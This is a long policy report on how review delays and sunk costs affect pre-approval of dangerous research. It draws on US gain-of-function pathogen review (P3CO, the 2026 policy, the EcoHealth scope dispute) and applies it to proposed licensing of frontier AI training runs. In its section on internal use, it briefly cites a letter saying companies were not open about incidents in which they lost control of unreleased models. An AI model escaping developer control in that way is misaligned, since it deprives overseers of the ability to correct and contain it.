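# Review delays, sunk costs and pressure to approve expensive frontier AI training runs

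## Prior review of dangerous research and what a frontier training run involves

In prior review, someone outside a project's team decides whether that project may start or continue. The US government has used it since the 2010s for experiments that could make dangerous viruses more dangerous, and some policy researchers and legislators have proposed something similar for the largest AI training runs. A training run is the sustained computation that produces an AI model, and a frontier run is one of the largest of its time.

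Reviews take time because a reviewer has to read the plan, question the people behind it and form a judgement. Meanwhile the applicant has to pay salaries, equipment may stand idle and a competitor may finish first. Both the delay and its cost can change the decision. A reviewer under pressure to finish may ask fewer questions, or approve with conditions a project that should have been refused. An applicant who expects a long wait may redesign the project to avoid review, or start spending early, which makes a refusal more expensive. Most of the evidence on how strong these effects are comes from fields other than AI.

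### Who decides on pathogen experiments

The nearest precedent comes from virology. In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Such changes also happen constantly in nature, and much of this research raises no special alarm. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, uses the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern" only for work that could make a microorganism more likely to sicken or kill people. The best-known cases are two 2012 studies in which researchers modified the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. In nature, H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them.

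Supporters of such experiments argue that they show which mutations to watch for before an outbreak. Critics reply that vaccines come from studying natural threats, and that a modified virus could escape. GAO interviewed eight experts, of whom four thought this research had helped lead to vaccines or treatments for specific viruses and four disagreed. Seven accepted that it can pose safety and security risks.

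US funding rules covered a narrower group of experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death on a large scale. It counts as enhanced if it results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. A virus that circulates in nature does not count as enhanced, however deadly it is, and the department also excluded surveillance work and vaccine development. The department's review of funding proposals expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens is called P3CO review.

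Several groups of people had a say in such a proposal, and their powers differed:

- Scientific peer reviewers judged whether the research was sound and worth doing.
- The funding agency, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided whether the work was likely to involve an enhanced pathogen. If so, it had to refer the proposal upward.
- A department-level panel, with members from security, law, ethics and public health as well as science, weighed the danger and made a recommendation.
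- The funding agency then took the final decision.

The panel judged proposals against eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It was to recommend against funding a proposal that failed any of them. It could also accept a project on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or added safeguards.

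Because of this order, every proposal had already received a favourable scientific review when it reached the panel. HHS lists four projects that went through P3CO review. The panel found two acceptable with changes and the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed. The funding agency followed its advice each time. Four cases are far too few to estimate a refusal rate, but they show that such a panel can object to work that has already passed scientific review.

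The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, has since replaced these rules. It bars federal money for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research. Less clear-cut cases, which the policy labels "potential", go to a single independent review body. That body again only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. Federal agencies had 90 days to set up the body, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects in June 2025, and federal funding for the potential cases stays suspended until the agencies issue their guidance and the new review is in place.

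Under both the old and the new rules, the government refuses a project by declining to pay for it. Privately funded work falls outside the review, although separate rules on handling listed dangerous agents may still apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The 2026 policy does not yet cover private work, but a government working group is to consider rules for it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

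### The stages of a frontier AI project

Building a frontier model involves more steps than the training run itself. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process into hardware, training and deployment. A finer division is more useful for questions of time and money, because the company spends money and gains knowledge at different points.

**Small experiments.** Researchers train many small models to compare data, designs and settings, then use the results to choose how to train the large one. Each experiment costs little compared with the final run, and the company can drop any of them. The trend across small models is a fair guide to how well a large model will predict text on average, but a much weaker guide to particular abilities, such as finding security flaws in software.

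**Reserving chips.** A frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips working together. Some developers own theirs, and many rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The large commitments begin at this stage, before there is a model to test, because a developer has to buy the hardware or sign for the capacity in advance.

**Pretraining.** The model starts as a set of random numbers with, as Smith puts it, "no intelligent capabilities whatsoever". Over weeks or months, the computation adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Each day uses chip time and electricity that nobody can recover. Abilities emerge along the way, and testers can examine saved copies of the unfinished model, but their findings may not hold for the finished one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based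 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training, which is also when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish.

**Post-training.** The developer trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and reason through problems step by step. This stage used to take about 1 percent of the computation. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. Post-training can add new abilities as well as refine the model's behavior. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed its large gains in mathematics and coding to this kind of training. So the company may already have paid for pretraining when the model acquires some of the abilities that most worry a reviewer.

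**Internal use.** Before customers get access to the model, the developer's staff use it for programming, research and safety tests. At this stage, testers can study something close to the finished product, and the model can already cause trouble. In a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

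**Release.** The developer offers the model to customers through a website or a programming interface, or publishes the whole model for anyone to download. Full publication is irreversible because copies spread beyond the developer's control. Smith points out that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems in models already in use. This happens partly because a model's abilities are not fixed when training ends. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more computing time, so a later user who can give the same model more of it may get better results than the original testers did.

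A developer therefore makes its largest spending commitments before there is a model to examine, and gets the best evidence about the model after spending most of the money to build it.

### Sunk, committed and avoidable cost

The amount a refusal would save depends on how much money has already been spent or committed when the decision is made. Suppose some neighbours need a city permit for a street party. They have spent $200 on printed posters, which no one will buy back. They have signed a contract to pay a band $500 whether or not it plays. They also plan to spend $800 on food but have not ordered it.

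The $200 is a sunk cost, which has already been spent and cannot be recovered. The $500 is a committed cost, which has not yet been spent but is owed under contract whatever the city decides. The $800 is an avoidable cost, which the neighbours save if the city refuses the permit. A refusal today therefore saves only $800 of the $1,500 budget, and a refusal after the neighbours have placed a non-cancellable food order saves nothing. If the band finds another booking and agrees to waive half its fee, $250 of the committed cost becomes avoidable.

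The same categories apply to the costs of a training project. Money already spent on salaries and computation is sunk. Rent on reserved chips is committed, unless the developer can cancel, sublet the chips or use them for other work. The cost of computation that the developer has neither used nor contracted for is avoidable. The share of costs in each category changes as the project advances, even if the plan and its dangers stay the same.

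The cost of delay is what a developer loses because a review makes it start or finish a training run later. The developer bears this cost even if the reviewers approve the run.

### Reviewing a plan and reviewing a release

A regulator could require licences at several of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The government could instead issue a single licence before development starts, or require one only for release and make it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

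Someone reviewing a training plan has to judge a model that does not exist yet, using the size of the run, the data, the security of the data centre, the tests the developer promises and the results that would make the developer stop. A release review examines a finished model before outsiders may use it. The reviewer can test the model directly, which is a great advantage, but by then the developer has already spent the money and some of the danger has passed. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing the model from a poorly secured computing cluster during training, which no later decision about release can undo.

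P3CO review belonged to the first kind. The panel worked from a proposal and judged what the research could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce. The 2026 policy keeps this forecasting and also requires researchers to halt at once and report within 24 hours if it turns out that their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A new AI model's abilities are harder to predict from its training plan than the effects of a described change to a named virus.

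As of December 2026, the United States has a form of release review, though no licensing statute behind it, and does not require developers to get permission to start a training run. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. China and the European Union have their own AI rules, which may or may not involve examining training plans.

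Anyone who wanted to add a plan review would have to define what counts as one project. A grant application is limited to a named team, a set of experiments and a sum of money, but a frontier model may depend on text that another model generated, on failed runs that engineers restarted partway, and on methods that an earlier model helped to discover. Ball and Ramakrishnan use such cases to argue against rules that apply once a model's training passes a set amount of computation, such as the 10^26 arithmetic operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used less computation than that, but it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They conclude that the law should apply to large developers as a whole. Individual runs could still be reviewed under their argument, but a review triggered only by the amount of computation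 would miss some capable models.

A difference in funding affects every comparison between pathogen research and frontier AI training. The pathogen projects under review depend mostly on public grants, so the government can refuse a project by withholding its own money. Private companies pay for frontier training runs, so a reviewer would need legal power to stop a company from spending its own funds.

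The other difference is scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count only five to ten US firms that build them. Research grants are small by comparison, although HHS gives no budgets for the four projects it lists. A month's wait is therefore a much heavier burden for a company with thousands of reserved chips than for a grant-funded laboratory, and it may put far more pressure on whoever has to decide about the company.

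## How long pathogen reviews took and where the time went

HHS has seldom given dates more precise than the year for the four projects that went through P3CO review, so estimates of how long each step took rely on official notices, news reports and one applicant's account. The available dates suggest that most of the waiting happened before the panel had anything to review.

### The path of a proposal

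An NIH application ordinarily went through the university's biosafety committee and then scientific peer review. P3CO review added steps after that, but only for proposals NIH was considering funding.

Next, the funding institute decided whether to refer the proposal to the department. In all four cases, that institute was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a NIAID programme officer first picked out proposals that might involve an enhanced pathogen, and an institute committee then decided which of them needed the extra review. GAO later reported that the researchers could accept that review, change or remove the experiments in question, or submit a new proposal.

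Each project went to the department with two further documents: a risk-benefit analysis, which weighed the knowledge the experiments might produce against their possible harms, and a risk mitigation plan, which described the safeguards. After the panel's recommendation, NIAID made its decision, wrote any new conditions into the grant and reported to HHS and the White House science office.

The 2017 HHS framework sets no time limit for any of these steps, so applicants could not tell when to expect an answer and officials had no deadline to meet. It has no review clock, meaning a set period in which the reviewer must decide, with rules for when it starts, when it pauses and what happens when it runs out.

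### The dated cases

The first long wait came before P3CO review existed. In January 2012, after a public outcry over the ferret experiments, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on trying to make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause lasted more than a year, according to WGBH's *scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). The 40 scientists who signed the statement ending it said they would resume only in countries with clear safety rules. The United States, the largest funder of influenza research, did not yet have such rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret studies from the Netherlands, had other funding, but work that depended on US money had to wait for the review rules the government issued in February 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies of H5N1 bird flu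 to require strict reviews* described those rules as the step that would let the research go ahead.

Two bird flu projects passed peer review that same year, and NIH funded them. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. On 17 October the government announced that it would stop funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH moved the two projects' money to other work within the same grants, so the laboratories kept their funding while the disputed experiments were on hold.

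NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). According to HHS, NIAID referred both projects to the panel in 2018 and released the money in 2019, after the panel had asked for changes. One of the laboratories, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was about to restart its experiments by 12 March 2019, when Cushman's *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study* (2019) described the continuing argument over them.

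Much less is public about the third review, which concerned a network of influenza research centres that NIAID referred in 2019. Accounts of the outcome conflict. HHS records that the panel found the enhanced-pathogen experiments unacceptable as proposed. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to other methods. In both accounts the enhanced-pathogen experiments did not go ahead, but neither gives the month when the panel received the proposal or finished reviewing it.

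The most detailed timeline comes from a scientist who spoke anonymously, for fear of a public backlash, in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. In 2021 the scientist's team noticed that part of the SARS-CoV-2 genome kept acquiring mutations as the virus spread among people. They built a slightly weakened version of the original Wuhan virus, then added the mutations to that version to make a second virus. The second virus multiplied faster in dishes and made animals sicker than the weakened one, though the scientist said neither multiplied as well as the original.

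In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to find out why. Peer reviewers thought the proposal worth funding but said it needed P3CO review first. The team disagreed, but NIH overruled them. The team submitted its paperwork in January 2024 and learned in July that the panel had rejected the proposal.

HHS lists one project referred in 2024, which consisted mainly of enhanced-pathogen work and received no funding. It is very probably the same proposal, but HHS does not publish details of projects it declines to fund. The HHS spokesperson did not address the scientist's specific complaints.

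| Case | Known dates | Total wait | Most time the panel could have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause on H5N1 transmission research | Pause starts January 2012, announced for 60 days; researchers end it January 2013; US rules follow in February 2013 | About 12 months, or 13 for work that needed US money | None, because no panel existed |
| Two bird flu projects | Peer review 2013; funding pause October 2014; pause ends December 2017; referral 2018; money released 2019 | About 53 months, from October 2014 to March 2019 | 15 months |
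| Influenza research centres | Referral 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| SARS-CoV-2 proposal | Application February 2022; papers submitted January 2024; rejection July 2024 | About 29 months | 6 months |
| Projects suspended in 2025 | Executive order May 2025; NIH suspension June 2025; replacement policy July 2026 | 13 months up to the new policy, and continuing after it | None, because the new review body did not yet exist |

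Only two rows describe P3CO reviews with dates precise enough to show how long each stage took. One relies on a single anonymous account, and the other takes its end date from a news report about one laboratory. Officials may have handled other proposals much faster at the referral stage, and those would leave no public record.

### Waiting for someone to write the policy

The longest waits came after the government had stopped the work but before it had decided how to review it. For the two bird flu projects, this wait lasted 38 of the 53 months. The government's advisory board on biosecurity took 19 months, until May 2016, to study the risks and recommend an extra review for the most dangerous experiments. The White House took another 8 months to turn the recommendation into guidance. In January 2017 HHS announced that adopting the guidance would be enough to lift the pause, but HHS took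 another 11 months to adopt its own version.

The pause covered 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. HHS identifies only two that later went to the panel. A rule drawn up quickly to stop dangerous work covered many more projects than the finished policy sent for review.

Supporters of the pause would say that at least some of the 38 months were useful. The pause's stated purpose was to hold back risky experiments while the government worked out whether their benefits justified them, and during that time nobody could use the affected grants to create a more transmissible virus. This defence is stronger for the 19 months of study than for the 11 months HHS spent adopting guidance it already had.

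The same thing happened in 2025. In early May, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days, until early September, to replace the existing rules. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The projects that NIH had suspended in June 2025 stayed suspended throughout.

According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and stopped some antibody research. Tuberculosis is dangerous, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd fit for rules prompted by fear of a fast-moving pandemic.

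Even with the policy published, the work cannot restart until the agencies issue their guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave a time limit of 120 days for that guidance, or mid-November 2026. The policy's opening section gives U.S. Government departments 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. If they take the full 180 days, the suspension will have lasted 19 months before the new review body can take up its first case.

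### Deciding whether a project needs the review

Whether the 2017 rules covered a project depended on what it could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce, but HHS never specified how likely the result had to be. One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others would take it to mean certain. HHS and CDC officials conceded that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to include a project when in doubt.

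Including doubtful cases makes sense if the worst outcome is a pandemic. It also means that researchers with fairly safe projects wait alongside those with dangerous ones, at least until someone has determined which projects are which.

In the SARS-CoV-2 case, the two sides seem to have disagreed about what to compare the mutated virus with. It was clearly enhanced compared with its weakened parent but not with the original Wuhan strain, and the team argued that the weakened virus could not compete with strains already infecting people. The mutations also came from nature. The framework exempts viruses that circulate in nature but does not specify which comparison applies when a researcher puts natural mutations into a weakened laboratory strain. NIH may well have been right to ask for a review, since the animals did get sicker. Even Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on the advisory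 board during the H5N1 dispute, told Undark he would need more information to judge whether the work crossed the line.

After the 2014 pause, NIH and other bodies also held up many influenza projects, including some that they later judged low-risk. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, said his grant was on hold for a few months although he considered the flu strain low-risk. Andrew Pekosz at Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal influenza. He was not proposing to make a new virus, and suspected that the grant reviewers had misunderstood the project. These are the researchers' own descriptions, and they have an interest in calling their work safe. Still, when uncertain rules delay a project for months that never needed the full review, they slow research without making it safer.

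A project flagged by mistake could not be cleared quickly. The HHS framework lets officials remove a pathogen from the enhanced category, but only if HHS and the White House science office agree after consulting the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Justice. Mark Denison, a member of the advisory board, pointed out in January 2023 that the board's draft for a new system also had no way to quickly exclude a project from oversight.

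### Preparing papers without a template

After losing the argument over whether it needed a review, the SARS-CoV-2 team had to work out what to submit. The panel asked for many biosafety documents but offered no template. "We had to craft what we thought they wanted," the scientist told Undark. The team spent hundreds of hours on the documents and more than a year going back and forth with officials.

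This must account for more than half of the 23 months between the application and the finished papers. Peer review and the argument over scope took the rest. Every NIH applicant waits months for peer review, so P3CO added somewhat less delay than the full timeline suggests.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) came to a similar view of the paperwork. In NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations*, a working group called the design of the review process "generally appropriate" but objected to the lack of instructions. HHS had not told its funding agencies how to carry out the framework, and the agencies had not told universities and researchers what to expect. As a result, the group found, nobody was clear about how long a review would take or what it required.

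The group also said that some researchers might avoid important experiments, or avoid building a career around certain pathogens, because they could not predict what the review would require. Review timelines don't record these opportunity costs, meaning the value of what people give up by choosing something else. The group called the costs "potential" and did not estimate them, so its finding is evidence that informed people were worried but doesn't measure how much research the country lost.

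The group recommended that the government publish its criteria for identifying risky projects, the questions reviewers would ask at each stage and the documents they expected to receive. It also recommended standard timelines, with separate ones for emergencies. The government had already published a similar guide for its older rules on research that others could misuse, and the group suggested copying it. A template would have taken little work to produce, and it might have saved the SARS-CoV-2 team months without making the panel's review less careful.

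By January 2023 the whole board had taken up the complaint. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that its chair, Gerald Parker, said researchers and officials had told the board that "long review delays must be avoided". Dennis Metzger, who led one of the working groups, wanted researchers to take the first step in identifying risky work, partly because people feared federal review would slow everything down. The members voted unanimously for the recommendations, with some changes.

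### What is left for the panel

Nobody outside the government knows how many days the panel spent on any proposal, but the SARS-CoV-2 team's timeline gives an upper limit for one. The team waited about 29 months in all and submitted its papers after 23, so the panel had the proposal for at most about six months, or a fifth of the total. It probably spent less time than that deliberating, because the team also had further exchanges with officials during those months.

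The funding pause accounted for 38 of the 53 months for the two bird flu projects, leaving 15. In that time, NIAID had to refer the projects, someone had to prepare the risk papers, the panel had to meet, and officials had to write the new conditions into the grants. Even if the panel had used all 15 months, its share of the total would have been 28 percent. Panel deliberation took up none of the 2012 pause or the 2025 suspension up to the new policy, because there was no panel.

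The division is slightly less clear in the SARS-CoV-2 case because the scientist attributed the document requests to the panel itself, so its members or staff may have worked on the case before January 2024. But the panel was still waiting for the papers in those months, and members could hardly decide on a plan they had not seen.

Six months is still a long time to wait. After looking at the timeline, Imperiale told Undark that even three months would be unacceptable. But a deadline for the panel alone would not have affected most of the wait. The 90-day target in the 2026 policy starts only when the reviewers receive the papers.

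The delay may also have affected the decision. The scientist said the panel rejected the proposal partly because so much time had passed that the findings might no longer be useful. Research on a fast-changing virus loses value as the months pass, but the danger of making an altered version may not fall as quickly. The balance of risk and benefit could therefore have been acceptable in 2022 and unacceptable by 2024, even though the experiments hadn't changed. An anonymous account isn't enough to establish how much the delay mattered relative to the panel's other reasons. The two bird flu projects went ahead after a much longer wait, but NIH had been funding both since before the pause.

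### Critics who thought the review too lenient

Many critics of P3CO review had a different complaint. They thought it let dangerous work through and hid the reasons.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued in a co-written 2014 paper that each experiment of this kind carries a small but real chance of starting an outbreak, and that safer methods could answer many of the same questions. He also doubted the benefits, because a laboratory result could mislead the people who were supposed to use it. One flu mutation had crippled a common strain in the laboratory but later helped a related strain spread in nature. Kawaoka defended the benefits and said the ferret work had already shown why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines.

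Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told the advisory board in January 2023 that he supported a wider definition of risky research and more openness about decisions. He also wanted the rules to cover privately funded work, according to the NSABB minutes. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, went further. He helped lead Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for strict regulation by an independent body. Its co-founder Bryce Nickels complained to Undark that insiders had long made the policies so as not to hinder research.

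HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of the panel's members, and GAO could not establish whether they had the right expertise. HHS officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that reviewers needed privacy to speak candidly. GAO accepted that the matter was sensitive, but thought HHS could describe the panel's expertise and methods without naming anyone. When the Wisconsin laboratory got its approval, critics again objected that they could not see how the panel had reached its decision.

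The number of referrals also partly supports the critics. NIH told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most of these would not have involved enhancing a pathogen, so the figure does not show how many reviews were missed. But the panel saw only four projects in about the same period, and it could examine only what a funding agency chose to send. GAO concluded that HHS had no assurance that it was seeing everything it should.

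So the review could be too slow for the few researchers who entered it, while others could avoid it too easily. Clearer rules would have helped with both problems by clearing low-risk projects sooner and making dangerous ones harder to overlook. There was disagreement about whether a wider definition would slow research. The board recommended extending review to pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, and the immunologist Gigi Gronvall warned the members that this would slow or stop necessary work. Rachel Levinson, a board member, expected the process to speed up anyway if researchers did the first sorting themselves.

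The 2026 policy is close to Levinson's idea. Researchers must now attest in writing whether their work might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and universities must check their answers. The new review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. That penalty gives cautious researchers good reason to report projects they are unsure about, which could fill the body's queue with the same kind of low-risk work that got stuck after 2014. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy leaves so much uncertain that it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu.

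## How researchers responded to slow reviews

Researchers who faced a slow or uncertain review could seek other funding, argue that the rule did not cover their project, give up the work or try to get the rule changed. Each response has at least one documented case, but fear of publicity, vague definitions and disagreement about the danger explain several of these cases better than delay does.

### Finding other money

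The H5N1 dispute is the clearest case of researchers responding to delay. When the influenza researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, US officials were still writing the funding rules. Fouchier told reporters that the group had stopped waiting for the Americans because it was unclear how long they would take, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

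NIH had paid for Fouchier's original ferret study, but he now planned to restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund. The money for that part was Dutch according to the Los Angeles Times and European according to Medical Xpress (2013). WFSU's *Feds Set New Rules For Controversial Bird Flu Research* reported that his Rotterdam laboratory had been running again for about a week when the US rules appeared in February. Kawaoka, whose experiments in Wisconsin depended on NIH funding, was still waiting.

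Fouchier does not seem to have been trying to avoid a refusal. He had already applied to NIH under the new rules so that he could use US money as well, and an NIH official said that both of the original ferret studies would have met the new criteria. He also did not move his laboratory, which had always been in the Netherlands. His case is good evidence that a scientist with two funders will start with whichever is ready first, but much weaker evidence that scientists move abroad to escape review. The anonymous coronavirus researcher raised that possibility with Undark, noting that not all other countries have the US rules, but gave no example of anyone who had left.

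The early restart may still have had a downside. Richard Ebright called it "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body in any country had weighed the experiments' risks against their benefits. The new US rules required officials to do some of that assessment, but Fouchier's work resumed without it.

### Arguing that the rule does not apply

The best-documented argument over scope began in May 2016, 19 months into the government's funding pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had a five-year, $3.1 million NIH grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China as one partner. An EcoHealth progress report described plans to test hybrid coronaviruses, some related to SARS and others to MERS, in mice with some human genes. The pause covered work likely to make either virus more dangerous.

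Two NIH officials, Erik Stemmy and Jenny Greer, replied that the experiments appeared to fall under the pause. They gave EcoHealth 15 days to send more information and withheld its next round of funding until it did, according to The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021). The article relied on notes that congressional staff had taken from the emails.

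EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, answered on 8 June. He argued that the hybrids were only SARS-like, that nobody had shown that their parent virus infected people, and that earlier research suggested they would be no more harmful than the parent. He offered to have the team stop and inform NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In the same letter he disclosed that the Wuhan laboratory had built two of the hybrids nine months earlier.

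The campaign group U.S. Right to Know later obtained NIH's internal emails through a lawsuit. According to the group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, Stemmy summarised the case for more than a dozen colleagues on 30 June and asked for their concerns. Linda Lambert, a branch chief, replied that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments, but Daszak's promise to stop satisfied her. Three colleagues agreed in about a line each. On 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply and adopted Daszak's condition in very similar words.

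After the letter had gone out, one of the three, Irene Glowinski, still wanted to know whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate approval for high-containment work. Her colleague Dennis Dixon warned that if the hybrids counted as a specially restricted agent, EcoHealth would need permission from another federal programme, which was "not simple". He then concluded that they probably did not count, and the group did not pursue the question or ask that programme.

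In 2018 one of the hybrids reached levels in the mice 10,000 times higher than its parent virus. The work continued, and NIH later told Congress that EcoHealth had broken the condition by failing to report the result immediately. Daszak replied that he had reported it in April 2018 and that no official had responded. He also argued that the team had measured something different from what the condition specified, and that the difference in virus levels had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Virologists who spoke to The Intercept rejected those last two arguments. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic.

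An NIH spokesperson defended the decision, saying the agency had added the stopping condition "out of an abundance of caution". NIH officials told GAO that the grant also fell outside the later P3CO rules, because nobody had shown the bat viruses to infect people and they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, said it was odd to exempt the viruses from rules about potential pandemic viruses when EcoHealth had justified the research on the grounds that such viruses might cause a pandemic.

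A study published three months before Daszak's letter had also concluded that the parent virus's group could infect people directly. Daszak cited the study but did not mention this conclusion. A wrong forecast can still have been reasonable when it was made, but here the officials relied heavily on the applicant's own account of the disputed point.

Daszak could win this argument because the wording was vague. It is harder to establish whether delay motivated him, because he gave scientific reasons and is not reported to have complained about slow reviews. He did stand to save a lot of time. NIH accepted his argument 29 days after he made it. If NIH had applied the pause, the disputed experiments would have waited at least another 17 months for it to end, and then possibly for a P3CO review. The SARS-CoV-2 team made a similar argument in 2022, lost, and waited more than two years.

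Other projects also resumed quickly. Ebright told a Senate subcommittee in August 2022 that at least 7 of the 18 projects NIH had stopped were allowed to restart almost immediately, according to the hearing record, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research* (U.S. Senate, 2023). Ebright's total of 18 is lower than the official 21, and some of the early restarts may have been proper, since the pause had covered low-risk work.

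### Giving up the work

The only evidence that researchers abandoned this kind of work is testimony. Nobody has published a count of laboratories that left the field, and a count would be hard to interpret. Michael Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern, so two or three departures would be a large change with many possible causes.

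Seema Lakdawala, an influenza researcher, told Undark that while she was working at NIH in the summer of 2014, she and her colleagues spent about a month searching freezers for misplaced samples. She said it began to feel like "a bit of a witch hunt". When she opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, she cut back her work with dangerous pathogens.

Two years later Lakdawala received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. University biosafety officers insisted that the viruses were on the government's restricted list and brought the police to confiscate them. The FBI then called her, and she hired a lawyer. Lakdawala said the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university said it had followed the proper procedures and consulted federal regulators. She now avoids such experiments because she does not want to go through that again.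 She was afraid of being treated as a suspect, so a quicker P3CO panel would have made no difference to her.

Her colleague Anice Lowen described a problem closer to delay. She said that reviewers and funders change their expectations without formally changing the rules, and a student can be two or three years into a project before discovering that it has become difficult to publish. Lowen also said that such students worry about personal attacks. Only the anonymous SARS-CoV-2 researcher clearly blamed long waits, along with uncertainty about what was allowed.

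The 2026 policy has drawn similar warnings. According to Huxiu, Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Some scientists who want tighter regulation also fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). These are predictions about a review system that had not yet started operating.

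Scientists disagree about whether fewer experiments would be a loss. Ebright told the senators that gain-of-function research of concern has no civilian practical use and that its risks nearly always outweigh its benefits. On that view, giving up such an experiment makes the world safer. Lakdawala thinks the experiments scientists now avoid may be critically important to public health. Better data on waiting times would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of the research.

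### Trying to change the rule

Lobbying is much easier to document because the people doing it want to be heard. In July 2014 about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a risk-benefit assessment of experiments that could create pandemic pathogens. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, helped start a rival campaign, Scientists for Science. Hundreds of scientists also signed its statement, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

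Racaniello's campaign began three months before the funding pause and more than three years before P3CO review existed, so it can't have been a response to either. He thought the proposed assessment was unnecessary. "You cannot tell scientists what to work on," he said on a podcast. His reason was that nobody knows where the next good result will come from.

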